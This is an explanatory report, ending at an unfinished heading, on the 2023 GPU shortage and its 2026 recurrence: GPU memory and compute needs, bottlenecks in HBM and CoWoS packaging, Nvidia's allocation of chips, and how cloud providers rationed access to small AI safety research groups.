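# The 2023 GPU shortage and its effect on academic and nonprofit AI safety research

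## What GPUs are and how small research groups rented them

During the 2023 GPU shortage, demand for the chips that train and run large AI models exceeded supply. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is similar work, and GPUs became the standard hardware for it during the 2010s. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies tried to buy or rent more of Nvidia's two leading data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the H100, than Nvidia could deliver. Cloud companies, which rent out GPUs over the internet, began to ration them.

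Safety groups, meaning university laboratories and nonprofits that do technical research on making AI systems safe, were among the smaller users of these chips. The effect of losing access to hourly rentals depended a good deal on how much hardware a group's experiments needed and on whether it rented chips at all, which many academic groups did not.

### Memory, nodes and GPU-hours

Researchers call the processing capacity they use to train, run or study a model "compute". With language models, the first obstacle is often memory. Each GPU has its own memory, which is separate from the computer's main memory and much faster. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and all of them must fit in GPU memory for the model to run at full speed. If one GPU has too little memory, the user splits the model across several.

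Those GPUs then have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections. Manufacturers usually mount eight data-centre GPUs in one server, or node, where a connection called NVLink joins them. Nvidia (2020) gave NVLink's speed on the A100 as 600 gigabytes per second, almost ten times that of PCIe, the ordinary connection between a computer's parts. Traffic between nodes needs a separate network, which in AI clusters is typically InfiniBand, a fast and costly kind of networking equipment.

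A model split across two nodes can run very slowly. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two nodes of an older Nvidia GPU, using software that divides every layer of the model between chips. Each GPU reached less than 5 per cent of its peak speed. Careful engineering avoids much of this loss. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on twelve nodes of eight A100s by keeping the heaviest traffic inside each node and sending only the rest over InfiniBand. A small group that finds two available nodes at a cloud company still needs the right network between them, and someone who knows how to use it, to run one model well across all sixteen GPUs.

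GPUs are rented by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. An eight-GPU node running for a day uses 192 GPU-hours. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open models for research. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, took 510 GPU-hours to train on A100s. The largest, with 12 billion, took 72,300, or about twelve days on 256 GPUs. Commercial models already took far more. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that the 70-billion-parameter model Meta released in July 2023 took 1,720,320 A100-hours. That run would take more than 24 years on a single eight-GPU node. A safety group with one node could not repeat the run, but it could download the finished model and study it or fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with a little further training.

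### The A100 and the H100 compared

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The A100 came with either 40 or 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory (Nvidia, 2021). The common version of the H100 also has 80 GB, so it cannot hold a larger model than the 80 GB A100, but it is faster. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with about 2 for the 80 GB A100, and its NVLink connection runs at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 600.

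How much this speeds up real work depends on the task. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read online post of August 2023 about supply and demand for the chips, estimated that the H100 was about 2.3 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit training, where each number takes up two bytes, and 3.5 times as fast at running a finished model. Much of the post relies on conversations with unnamed cloud executives, but *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check on the training figure. It extrapolated from short test runs to estimate how long nine models would take to train, and found that eight H100s would be between 1.6 and 2.4 times as fast as eight A100s. The 2.3 estimate looks right for language models with a few billion parameters and somewhat high for most of the others.

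Research groups can use A100s when H100s are unavailable, since the same experiment fits in memory, though it takes about twice as long. Consumer cards are a much weaker substitute. The RTX 3090, a desktop GPU popular with academics, has 24 GB of memory and cost about $1,300 in 2024, when an 80 GB A100 cost $19,000. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days to train on eight A100s and 1,250 days on eight RTX 3090s.

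### What a 70-billion-parameter model needs

The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 GB at two bytes each. That is too much for one 80 GB GPU, but two can hold it with 20 GB left over for the model's working data. A cloud executive quoted in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* likewise said that customers who ran Llama 2 needed two A100s. Customers using the 40 GB version of the A100 would need at least four.

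Training takes several times more memory. The GPUs have to store the parameters, a gradient for each one (a number that sets how the next training step will change it), and the running averages kept by Adam, the most common training algorithm. *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training very large models on one GPU, counts at least 12 bytes per parameter in total. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16, because the method they describe also keeps a second, more precise copy of the parameters. Neither count includes activations, the intermediate results of each calculation, which can add a great deal.

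| Task, for 70 billion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model in 16-bit form | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| Train all of it, lower count | 12 | 840 GB | 11 |
| Train all of it, higher count | 16 | 1,120 GB | 14 |

An eight-GPU node has 640 GB of memory in total, which is too little to retrain every parameter of such a model by the ordinary method. A group that wants to do this needs a second node and a fast network between the two, and using two nodes instead of one makes a large difference to a laboratory that rents.

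There are ways around the limit. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) compressed a model's parameters to four bits each, froze them, and trained only a small set of added ones. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, small enough for one GPU, and in their tests the results matched those of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. The paper came out in May 2023, during the shortage, and must have softened the effect for some groups. It didn't help researchers who needed to train a model from the start or change all of its original parameters. Offloading, which moves some of the training data structures into the computer's ordinary memory, is more general, but Khandelwal and colleagues warn that moving data back and forth can slow training considerably.

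### From hourly rental to a machine room

A research group can get GPUs in several ways, and the main difference between them is who pays when a machine stands idle.

With on-demand rental, the customer starts a machine, pays by the hour and stops paying when the work is done. The provider bears the cost of idle hours, so the hourly price has to cover them, and the provider doesn't promise that a machine will be free. *Cloud GPUs* (Karayev and Frye, 2023), a guide to the rental market, noted that most providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Lambda, sold machines in preset configurations, so a customer could not always choose how many GPUs to take. The guide also covered two variants. A pre-emptible machine is cheaper, but the provider can take it back at any time, so the customer has to save work often. A "serverless" GPU service starts a machine when a job arrives and charges nothing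 between jobs, but the job has to wait while the machine starts up.

With reserved capacity, the provider holds a fixed number of GPUs for a customer for a fixed term, and the customer pays for every hour whether or not anyone uses them. In return, the GPUs are available whenever the customer needs them. A company that trains models around the clock wastes little money this way, but a doctoral student who needs eight GPUs for the two weeks before a conference deadline, and then none for two months, would pay mostly for idle time.

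A group can also buy servers and place them in somebody else's data centre, which supplies space, electricity and cooling for a fee. The group then bears the whole risk that the hardware sits idle or becomes obsolete when a newer chip arrives, but it doesn't have to run a building. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* puts power and hosting at 10 to 15 per cent of the total cost of a cluster, so most of the cost is equipment. A group that runs its own machine room must also provide the power supply, the cooling and the staff to replace failed parts. A university can spread this burden by sharing the machines among departments, an option that a nonprofit with ten employees doesn't have.

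Owning can nonetheless be much cheaper per hour. Khandelwal and colleagues compared a machine with eight 80 GB A100s, which cost less than $200,000 to own, with an equivalent reserved at Amazon for five years at about $650,000. The ownership figure probably covers little besides hardware, since eight A100s at the price they quote come to $152,000. Excluding electricity, space and staff, the owned machine could sit idle for two-thirds of those five years and still cost less per hour of use than the reserved one in constant use. Owning therefore makes sense for anyone with steady work, $200,000 and somewhere to put the machine. Small groups often lacked at least one of these, so on-demand rental suited them as long as providers had machines available.

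### Safety groups and their compute before 2023

The field was small. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed the groups they knew of, with rough guesses at their size. On the academic side were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about twenty staff, and the laboratories of individual professors such as Jacob Steinhardt, with about nine doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and David Krueger, with seven students. The nonprofits included:

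- Redwood Research, with 12 to 15 research staff;
- the Center for AI Safety, with 7 to 10;
- FAR, announced in July 2022, with perhaps nine;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 11;
- the Alignment Research Center, with three.

These eight had about eighty people in total. The true number was higher, since Larsen and Lifland said they had left out most academics.

Not all of these groups needed many GPUs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on mathematics, and much of the Alignment Research Center's work was theoretical. Even the experimental groups often used small models. In its best-known project of the period, described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood trained classifiers to detect descriptions of injury in stories, then paid people to find examples that fooled them. The classifiers had 304 million parameters.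 At 16 bytes per parameter, that is about 5 GB before activations, which leaves plenty of room on a single A100. The paper says that larger models would probably have performed substantially better, but that they would leave the basic problem unchanged. A shortage of A100s was a bigger threat to larger follow-up experiments than to projects of this size.

University groups mostly used hardware that their institutions already owned. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes a common pattern in which researchers try out a method on a personal workstation with a single 48 GB GPU, then move to a handful of eight-GPU A100 nodes shared across the department or university. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud compute. The survey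 is limited evidence for the years before 2023, because it ran in April 2024 and reached only fifty researchers, found through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. But Khandelwal and colleagues explain that owning tends to cost less than renting, which was also true before the shortage. A laboratory that used its institution's hardware could therefore continue its experiments even if hourly rentals became unavailable, at least until it needed more than the shared nodes could offer.

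Nonprofits had no university cluster to use, so they depended more on the rental market than university groups did. Unless they bought servers, they opened accounts with cloud companies and paid from their own funds or from grants. Redwood used its own funds for the injury project.

The remaining route was donated computing time, which academics also used. One research group at the workshop had $70,000 in credits for Oracle's cloud, and Google lent researchers time on TPUs, its own AI chips. The largest gift to work with a safety purpose may have been the 96 A100s that CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, provided for GPT-NeoX-20B. The volunteer collective EleutherAI built this model partly so that outsiders could do safety and interpretability research on a large language model. When Black and colleagues released it in April 2022, before the shortage, they warned that access to the model was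 not enough, because fine-tuning it took far more compute than running it and many of the people they hoped to reach had none. They offered to help such researchers find some.

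## Why A100s and H100s ran short and which buyers Nvidia supplied first

Before the shortage, CoreWeave could spare 96 A100s for EleutherAI. By the summer of 2023, companies with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend were waiting months for similar chips. Nvidia could not raise output quickly, mainly because two manufacturing steps had almost no spare capacity.

### From wafer to working server

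Nvidia designs its GPUs and pays other companies to make them. First, TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, prints the processors on thin silicon discs called wafers. TSMC had spare capacity for this step in 2023. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that use of TSMC's N5 process, which shares a factory with the H100's process, had fallen below 70 per cent of capacity because PC and smartphone sales were weak. Nvidia could therefore order wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them, almost finished, until there was capacity for the later steps.

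Each H100 processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected by vertical wires. Five stacks of 16 GB sit beside the processor and make up its 80 GB. The short distance allows each stack to have a connection 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times the width of an ordinary memory module's, which makes the GPU's memory very fast. HBM is also difficult to manufacture. Patel and colleagues put the share of SK Hynix, a South Korean company, at over 95 per cent of the market for HBM3, the generation that most H100s used. Samsung expected to ship its own version in the second half of 2023 and Micron was further behind, so Nvidia had no second supplier ready when orders jumped early that year.

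TSMC joins the processor to its memory in a packaging process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them, and then mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the circuit board. The interposer is a tenth of a millimetre thick, and large ones can crack during production. Nearly all leading data-centre GPUs went through CoWoS, including the A100, so Nvidia could not get around the packaging shortage by making more of its older chip. Nvidia also had to share TSMC's packaging lines with Google, AMD, Amazon and others designing their own AI chips.

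In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, confirmed that the company had no difficulty making enough AI processors but had too little CoWoS packaging capacity to meet all of its customers' needs. TSMC planned to double that capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. The shortage affected only a small part of TSMC's business. AI processors accounted for about 6 per cent of its sales, and the company forecast that its total revenue would fall by about 10 per cent in 2023.

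Output could not rise within months for several reasons. Weak demand for PCs and phones had left spare capacity in most of the chip industry, but HBM and CoWoS already served mainly AI customers. According to Patel and colleagues, the spare capacity in both had run out in the first quarter of 2023. In June TSMC opened a packaging plant larger than all its other packaging plants combined, but it had yet to install most of the equipment. It could convert some machines normally used for smartphone chips, though only for certain steps. Intel, Samsung and some specialist packaging firms had comparable methods, but none was producing in high volume. TSMC also had reason to be cautious about building too much. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts on the July call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term.

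Production was slow even without delays. Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives an unconfirmed estimate, based on a conversation in the industry, that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready to sell. If that is right, extra chips that Nvidia ordered in February 2023 would have reached buyers in August at the earliest.

Liu blamed the packaging shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Estimates of the shortfall are rough. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report in which industry insiders put TSMC's annual capacity at 150,000 to 300,000 units, more than 20 per cent below what customers wanted. Unfilled orders accumulate, so a supplier that can meet 80 per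 cent of its orders builds up a backlog of about three months' output over a year. Adding six months of production time gives a wait of roughly nine months, consistent with the H100 lead times of 8 to 11 months given in Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*.

After packaging, manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build the GPUs into servers, and a missing part can delay an order at this stage too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that what people call a Hopper GPU (Hopper is the H100's generation) has 35,000 parts and weighs 70 pounds, evidently referring to the assembled system rather than the chip alone. Pascal described lead times in August 2023 as terrible for eight-GPU servers and good for four-GPU servers, because nearly everyone wanted the larger server. A small laboratory with the money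 to buy could therefore have got a four-GPU server sooner, and four H100s are more than enough to run the largest Llama 2 model.

The last step is installation in a data centre. Business Insider's *Nvidia is throwing its weight around* quotes Raul Martynek, chief executive of the data-centre company DataBank, as saying that Nvidia would not ship GPUs to a customer who could not certify that it had somewhere to put them. Startups that rented from a cloud company could skip much of the wait because the company had usually ordered its GPUs already. Pascal thought that a startup asking for 5,000 GPUs in August 2023 would get 2,000 to 4,000 within four or five months and the rest within about six.

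### How many chips buyers wanted

In the best-known estimate of demand, Pascal guessed how many H100s each large buyer wanted. The total was about 432,000, worth roughly $15 billion at $35,000 each.

| Buyers | H100s wanted, as guessed by Pascal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or 100,000 and more |
| Inflection | 22,000 |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, for their clouds | 120,000 (30,000 each) |
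| CoreWeave, Lambda and other specialist GPU clouds | 100,000 |
| Anthropic, Character, Helsing and Mistral | 40,000 (10,000 each) |

The total of 432,000 uses the higher number for Meta, which Pascal got from a source he didn't name. The lower number gives a total of 357,000, or about $12.5 billion. He called the numbers "total ballparks and guessing" and warned that some chips were counted twice, under both the cloud company that would buy them and the customer that would rent them. He said OpenAI, Inflection, Anthropic and Character all rented from cloud companies in the table, so some of the 92,000 chips under their names are probably duplicates. He also thought that many companies would spread their purchases over time. But he left out Chinese companies, which wanted a version of the H100 made for export to China, and financial firms, some of which were ordering hundreds or thousands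 of GPUs.

Nvidia's sales give some idea of whether Pascal's $15 billion total was reasonable. It was about three and a half times what Nvidia's data-centre business, which also includes networking equipment and other chips, took in between February and April 2023 ($4.28 billion). But sales then grew quickly. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports data-centre revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2024, up 27 per cent on the previous quarter and 409 per cent on the year. Those increases imply revenue of about $14.5 billion for August to October 2023 and only $3.6 billion for the last quarter before the shortage. Nvidia was by then selling more in three months than Pascal's entire list was worth, and the largest buyers still wanted more. Even with its double counting, his total was probably too low as an estimate of what the market would buy over the following year.

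Part of the demand came from the shortage itself. A company that needs 1,000 GPUs but expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to ask for 2,000, and a company that needs none until next year has a reason to order now. An executive at a specialist cloud told Pascal that the cycle reinforced itself, as scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, which led companies to hoard them and made the scarcity worse. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues described similar behavior, including startups buying GPUs with no proven use for them, more than a dozen large companies training language models on their own data, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. Chinese companies had a further motive to buy because they expected the United States to tighten its export controls. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was supposedly ordering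 more than $1 billion worth of GPUs.

It is hard to say how much of this buying was hoarding and how much was optimism about AI. The clearest evidence for hoarding came in early 2024, when waiting times fell and some companies that had bought many H100s tried to resell them or cut their orders because unused stock was expensive to keep.

### How Nvidia chose between buyers

Pascal believed that Nvidia raised prices to some extent to reduce demand, but that an H100 order ultimately depended on whether Nvidia wanted to supply the customer.

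Nvidia has confirmed only the outline of how it allocates chips. When an analyst asked Huang about allocation in February 2024, he replied, "We allocate fairly", without defining "fairly", and added that the company tried to avoid allocating chips unnecessarily. He also said that cloud companies knew in advance which products they would get, roughly when, and in what quantity. Robison (2024) noted in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that Huang might want to say this publicly because customers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or turn to a competitor such as AMD.

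A more detailed account comes from Pascal's unnamed executives. Several worked at specialist GPU clouds, which were competing for the same chips as the largest general cloud companies, the hyperscalers. According to Pascal, allocation worked roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia set an allocation for each direct customer, such as Microsoft's cloud, Azure.
2. A cloud that wanted more could tell Nvidia who would use the extra chips. A request for 10,000 H100s for Inflection was a different matter from a request for 10,000 to add to Azure's general stock.
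3. If Nvidia was enthusiastic about the end user, it would usually supply the chips without counting them against the cloud's existing allocation. It preferred famous brands and startups with strong pedigrees.
4. A buyer could also improve its chances with a bigger order, more money up front and a low risk of failing to pay.

The second step has some support. Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023), a summary of a July 2023 news report, says that Nvidia was asking small cloud companies for their customers' names. This doesn't prove that Nvidia used the names to decide whom to favour, because it could also have wanted them to detect hoarding or two clouds ordering chips for the same startup.

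Inflection, a chatbot startup, is the usual example of a favoured buyer. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the investors who put $1.3 billion into it in June 2023. Inflection had already used 3,500 H100s for one model, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that it would have 22,000 running by December. At Pascal's price, those would cost about $770 million. An executive at a specialist cloud company took this as a sign that Nvidia guaranteed chips to startups it was close to, since Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave, where Inflection tested a large cluster. But Inflection was also placing one of the largest orders and had the money to pay for it, so a supplier with no stake in the company might well have served it early too.

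Nvidia's choice between cloud providers is better documented, although mostly through press reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all selling or developing AI chips that could replace Nvidia's. The Information reported that Nvidia was diverting some of its limited supply away from the biggest clouds for this reason, and that CoreWeave had received a generous share. A second article in The Information, from late July 2023, also named Lambda and Crusoe as beneficiaries. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia in talks to invest in AI cloud company Lambda Labs* says Lambda and CoreWeave received preferential supplies. Pascal heard the same theory from his sources but labelled it speculation.

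CoreWeave's growth fits the theory. Its revenue was about $25 million in 2022, and within months of getting the new chips it was on course for more than $600 million a year. Pascal estimated from bookings that it would have 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, compared with about 25,000 at Google's cloud. Brannin McBee, a co-founder, told VentureBeat in August 2023 that CoreWeave had been supplying H100s to AI laboratories since April, and that customers would not get them from Google until the fourth quarter. He had an interest in saying so. He also said that CoreWeave built better systems and got Nvidia's products to market faster, which may be part of the explanation. But large cloud providers still accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024, so they remained its main customers.

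Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, told VentureBeat that the company was "building plenty" of GPUs and that people who spoke of a GPU shortage really meant a backlog of some other component on the board. He said much of the trouble at cloud companies came from stock they had already sold to other customers, and he suggested that some buyers had planned badly. His claim about components agrees with what TSMC told its investors about packaging, if packaging and memory count as components. A component backlog explains why there were too few finished products in total, but not who received them, which is what smaller buyers were complaining about.

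A university laboratory or small nonprofit had none of the advantages on Pascal's list. It had no famous brand and could not prepay for a large order. If it rented GPUs from a cloud company, Nvidia probably did not know about it, and its access depended on what the company had left after serving customers who had committed to hundreds or thousands of GPUs. No source shows that Nvidia decided against research groups, but the criteria its customers described would have put them last anyway.

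France's competition authority has looked at the question most closely. In an opinion adopted in June 2024, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) concluded that Nvidia appeared to hold a dominant position in the components needed to train large AI models. It confirmed that users were having difficulty getting GPUs and noted that several companies feared unfair practices. Investigators had made an unannounced inspection in the graphics-card sector in September 2023. The opinion lists discriminatory behaviour, supply restrictions, price fixing and unfair contract terms, but takes that list from a study by France Digitale, a startup association, based on interviews with about 40 companies. SiliconANGLE (2024) presented these as risks that the authority itself had found, and reported that French regulators intended to bring charges. The opinion assesses the market and doesn't find that Nvidia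 broke the law or allocated chips unfairly. Under European competition law, a dominant company commits an offence only if it abuses its position.

Nvidia has since become more involved with the smaller cloud companies. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI startups to loosen Big Tech's grip*, it now offers young cloud companies financial guarantees so they can afford its chips. It also promises to lease back any GPUs they can't find customers for, and takes a share of their cloud revenue in return.

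### When the shortage began and when it eased

Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Lambda announced H100 services in March 2023, mostly as previews or with limited availability. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) reported that by 14 April, five months after ChatGPT's release, the hyperscalers and Oracle were restricting access to GPUs. It also relayed the view that chipmakers had failed to foresee the rush into AI and that supply chains were not to blame. That is compatible with what TSMC said in July. TSMC and SK Hynix had sized their packaging and memory lines for the demand they expected before ChatGPT, and the lines became a bottleneck when demand exceeded that forecast.

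The shortage was at its worst in the second half of 2023. In July, Patel and colleagues expected the H100 to remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024. In August, Pascal's contacts told him that Microsoft and Google had effectively no capacity left for a company seeking hundreds or thousands of H100s, and that Amazon was close to running out. Nvidia was increasing its deliveries throughout this period, but new orders absorbed the added supply. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, had promised substantially more supply in the second half of the year than in the first, and the revenue figures confirm the increase.

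The shortage eased in early 2024, well before the point at which TSMC had forecast it could meet all of its customers' orders. Lead times for the H100 fell to three or four months, and renting one from Amazon, Google or Microsoft became much easier. Tom's Hardware noted that companies training their own large language models still struggled, because they needed tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one place, and some were waiting months for them. A year later, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google rumored to be looking to rent latest Nvidia AI GPU*.

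The acute shortage therefore lasted about a year, from spring 2023 to early 2024, for someone who wanted a few GPUs, while for the largest AI companies it eased but did not really end.

### Why GPUs ran short again in 2026

Demand for H100s held up in late 2025 and then rose, although most people in the market had expected them to become cheap once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived in quantity. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026, and by March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100 or its immediate successors for any length of time. A one-year H100 contract cost almost 40 per cent more than in October 2025.

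In 2023, according to Pascal's sources, most customers with hundreds or thousands of H100s at the specialist clouds were new startups building language models from scratch. OpenAI was also short of GPUs for running its finished models, but it had unusually many users. By 2026, inference, the use of finished models, was driving the market. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, often with several working at once. Each step means running the model again, so one request can take far more computing than a single chatbot answer. The firm's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators and the growing use of open models also added to demand.

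The new supply problem was ordinary memory. Besides the HBM attached to its GPUs, a server needs a large amount of standard memory, and in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for the two main types were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. In response, server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then found that new clusters would no longer pay for themselves and delayed or abandoned them, so fewer GPUs reached the rental market than otherwise would have. HBM was also scarce again. Wafers were scarce too, at least for TSMC's newer N3 process, whereas in 2023 TSMC had more wafer capacity than it could use.

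Older chips were also slower to come back onto the market. Companies with too many H100s had resold them in early 2024, but in 2026 AI companies renewed contracts on H100s they had rented two or three years before, in some cases at the original price and through 2028. As in the earlier shortage, cloud companies hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further, which pushed prices up.

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to open before August or September, and that some of the largest specialist clouds had stopped selling single nodes. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, since it helps AI companies find GPUs to rent and sells market data to investors. But its price index draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which is a firmer basis than the guesses available in 2023.

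## How cloud companies rationed GPUs: waitlists, minimum orders and long contracts

Contract prices for GPUs hardly moved in 2023, although a shortage usually pushes prices up until enough buyers drop out. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of the year and $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half, when the shortage was at its worst. Cloud companies instead chose between customers mainly through waitlists, approval forms, minimum orders and long contracts. These favoured customers who wanted the most GPUs for the longest time.

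### Why hourly prices did not rise until the queue cleared

Companies that offer on-demand rental post an hourly price and seldom change it. According to SemiAnalysis, the price stays constant while the share of machines in use rises and falls. A provider with many idle machines will eventually cut its price, and a provider with none may raise it if it expects customers to keep renting at the higher price. Until the price changes, a customer who arrives during a surge in demand finds the old price still posted but no machines available.

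Prices rise quickly where providers let them move with demand, as Amazon does for pre-emptible machines. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for the B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, on those machines. SemiAnalysis' general price index for the same chip was $3.68 in April.

Lambda kept the price of its A100s too low. Shadeform, a company that rents out machines from many clouds through one interface, tracked single A100s at eight providers over three months around the end of 2023. Goode reported in *NVIDIA A100 GPUs* that Lambda's hourly prices were 40 to 50 per cent below what Shadeform's analysis predicted, and that Lambda had "practically 0 availability". Many people would gladly have paid more, but Lambda did not raise its prices until 2024, when it raised them even for customers whose machines had been running since 2023.

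Goode mentions a common theory that Lambda used cheap hourly machines to attract customers and then sold them reserved capacity, though he had no inside knowledge of the company. CoreWeave had little incentive to raise hourly prices. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*, a summary of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that committed contracts brought in 96 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Even if all of the other 4 per cent had come from hourly rental, doubling the hourly price would have added only 4 per cent to revenue.

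The hourly rental market was small partly because providers filled contracts first. SemiAnalysis describes much of the short-term market as residual capacity, meaning what is left after contracts are filled. Runpod and Lambda are exceptions, since both set out to offer substantial capacity by the hour. Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 GPUs, with 900 under contract and 100 rented by the hour. If contract demand rises by about 11 per cent, contract customers take all 1,000 and hourly customers lose access, even though total demand has grown only modestly.

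Customers also kept hourly machines off the market. Someone who stops a machine during a shortage may not get it back, so it can make sense to keep paying for it while it sits idle. SemiAnalysis saw this in 2026, when customers refused to give up on-demand machines even after prices rose. The incentive must have been at least as strong in 2023, because the hourly price could be low. *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, an undated guide apparently from that year, shows Lambda cutting its price for one H100 from $2.40 an hour to $1.99. At $1.99, leaving the GPU idle for a weekend cost about $96.

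### Quotas, approval forms and waitlists

Cloud companies set a quota for each account that caps how many machines of a given type the customer can run. Quotas existed long before the shortage, to limit fraud and accidental bills, and a new account's quota for large GPUs is often zero until the company agrees to raise it. A higher quota allows the customer to start a machine but doesn't reserve one, so a researcher could get approval and then find none available.

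Before the shortage, cloud customers could usually get more GPUs by asking for them. George Sivulka, who ran the AI software company Hebbia, told his cloud provider when he needed more GPU servers as the company grew. By August 2023, his contacts at the cloud companies either didn't answer or put him on a four-month waitlist, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. The same report mentions waits of up to nine months among startups backed by the venture capital firm Index Ventures, and of almost a year in some other cases.

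Sivulka was describing his own experience, and an investor at Index Ventures said nine months was the longest wait among its companies. The report doesn't attribute the wait of almost a year to anyone. These are anecdotes from startups, and people are more likely to tell a reporter about a long wait than a short one, but they fit earlier reporting. eMarketer's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace*, which summarises a 2023 article in The Information, says customers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were waiting months to rent GPUs. Nvidia was then two to three months behind on new orders for cloud servers, so a cloud company that had run out could not restock quickly.

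Specialist GPU clouds filled up too. Clay Pascal reports in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* that one provider told him it had effectively sold out until the end of 2023. CoreWeave's website lists a news headline from 9 August 2023 in which a "Leading Cloud GPU Provider" says Nvidia's best AI chips are sold out until 2024. Both statements may well come from the same company, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

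With a four-month wait, a doctoral student facing a conference deadline would have had to join Sivulka's list before knowing which experiments the paper needed.

It is also unclear how much a place on a waitlist helped. Sivulka asked customers and other contacts to help make his case to the cloud companies, which would have been pointless if the companies served buyers strictly in order. OpenAI had priority, according to eMarketer. One of Pascal's anonymous sources said that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' access to GPUs and making them queue. If Microsoft's own staff had to wait, a new customer with a small order was unlikely to get priority.

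For the newest chips, providers often picked their customers individually. Google opened its H100 service on 10 May 2023 as a private preview. Other companies asked for an application. According to the H100 guide, Runpod used its form to ask what the GPUs were for, how many the customer needed, what kind of network they required and how long they planned to stay. A provider needs most of this information to prepare a machine, but can also easily use it to put large, long orders first.

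The guide lists what a newcomer could get at each company:

| Provider | H100s for a new customer | Hourly price per GPU | Lowest reserved price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | At least one, immediately | $2.40, later $1.99 | $1.89 |
| FluidStack | Up to about ten, immediately | Unclear | $2.40, later $1.99 |
| Runpod | Up to 64, after approval | None shown | $2.30 |
| CoreWeave | Some, after approval | $4.25 | $2.23 |
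| Microsoft, Oracle | Some, after approval | None shown | None shown |
| Amazon, Google, Crusoe, Vast.ai | None | None | None |

The guide's author did not go through the approval process at Lambda, FluidStack, CoreWeave, Microsoft or Oracle, so the table mostly shows what companies offered rather than what they delivered. Some of the offers look optimistic. The guide says Lambda would supply up to 60,000 H100s on a three-year contract, which is more than Pascal thought CoreWeave had booked in total. Still, two relatively small companies offered to rent out a single H100 immediately, while Amazon and Google had none to offer.

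### Minimum orders, long terms and money up front

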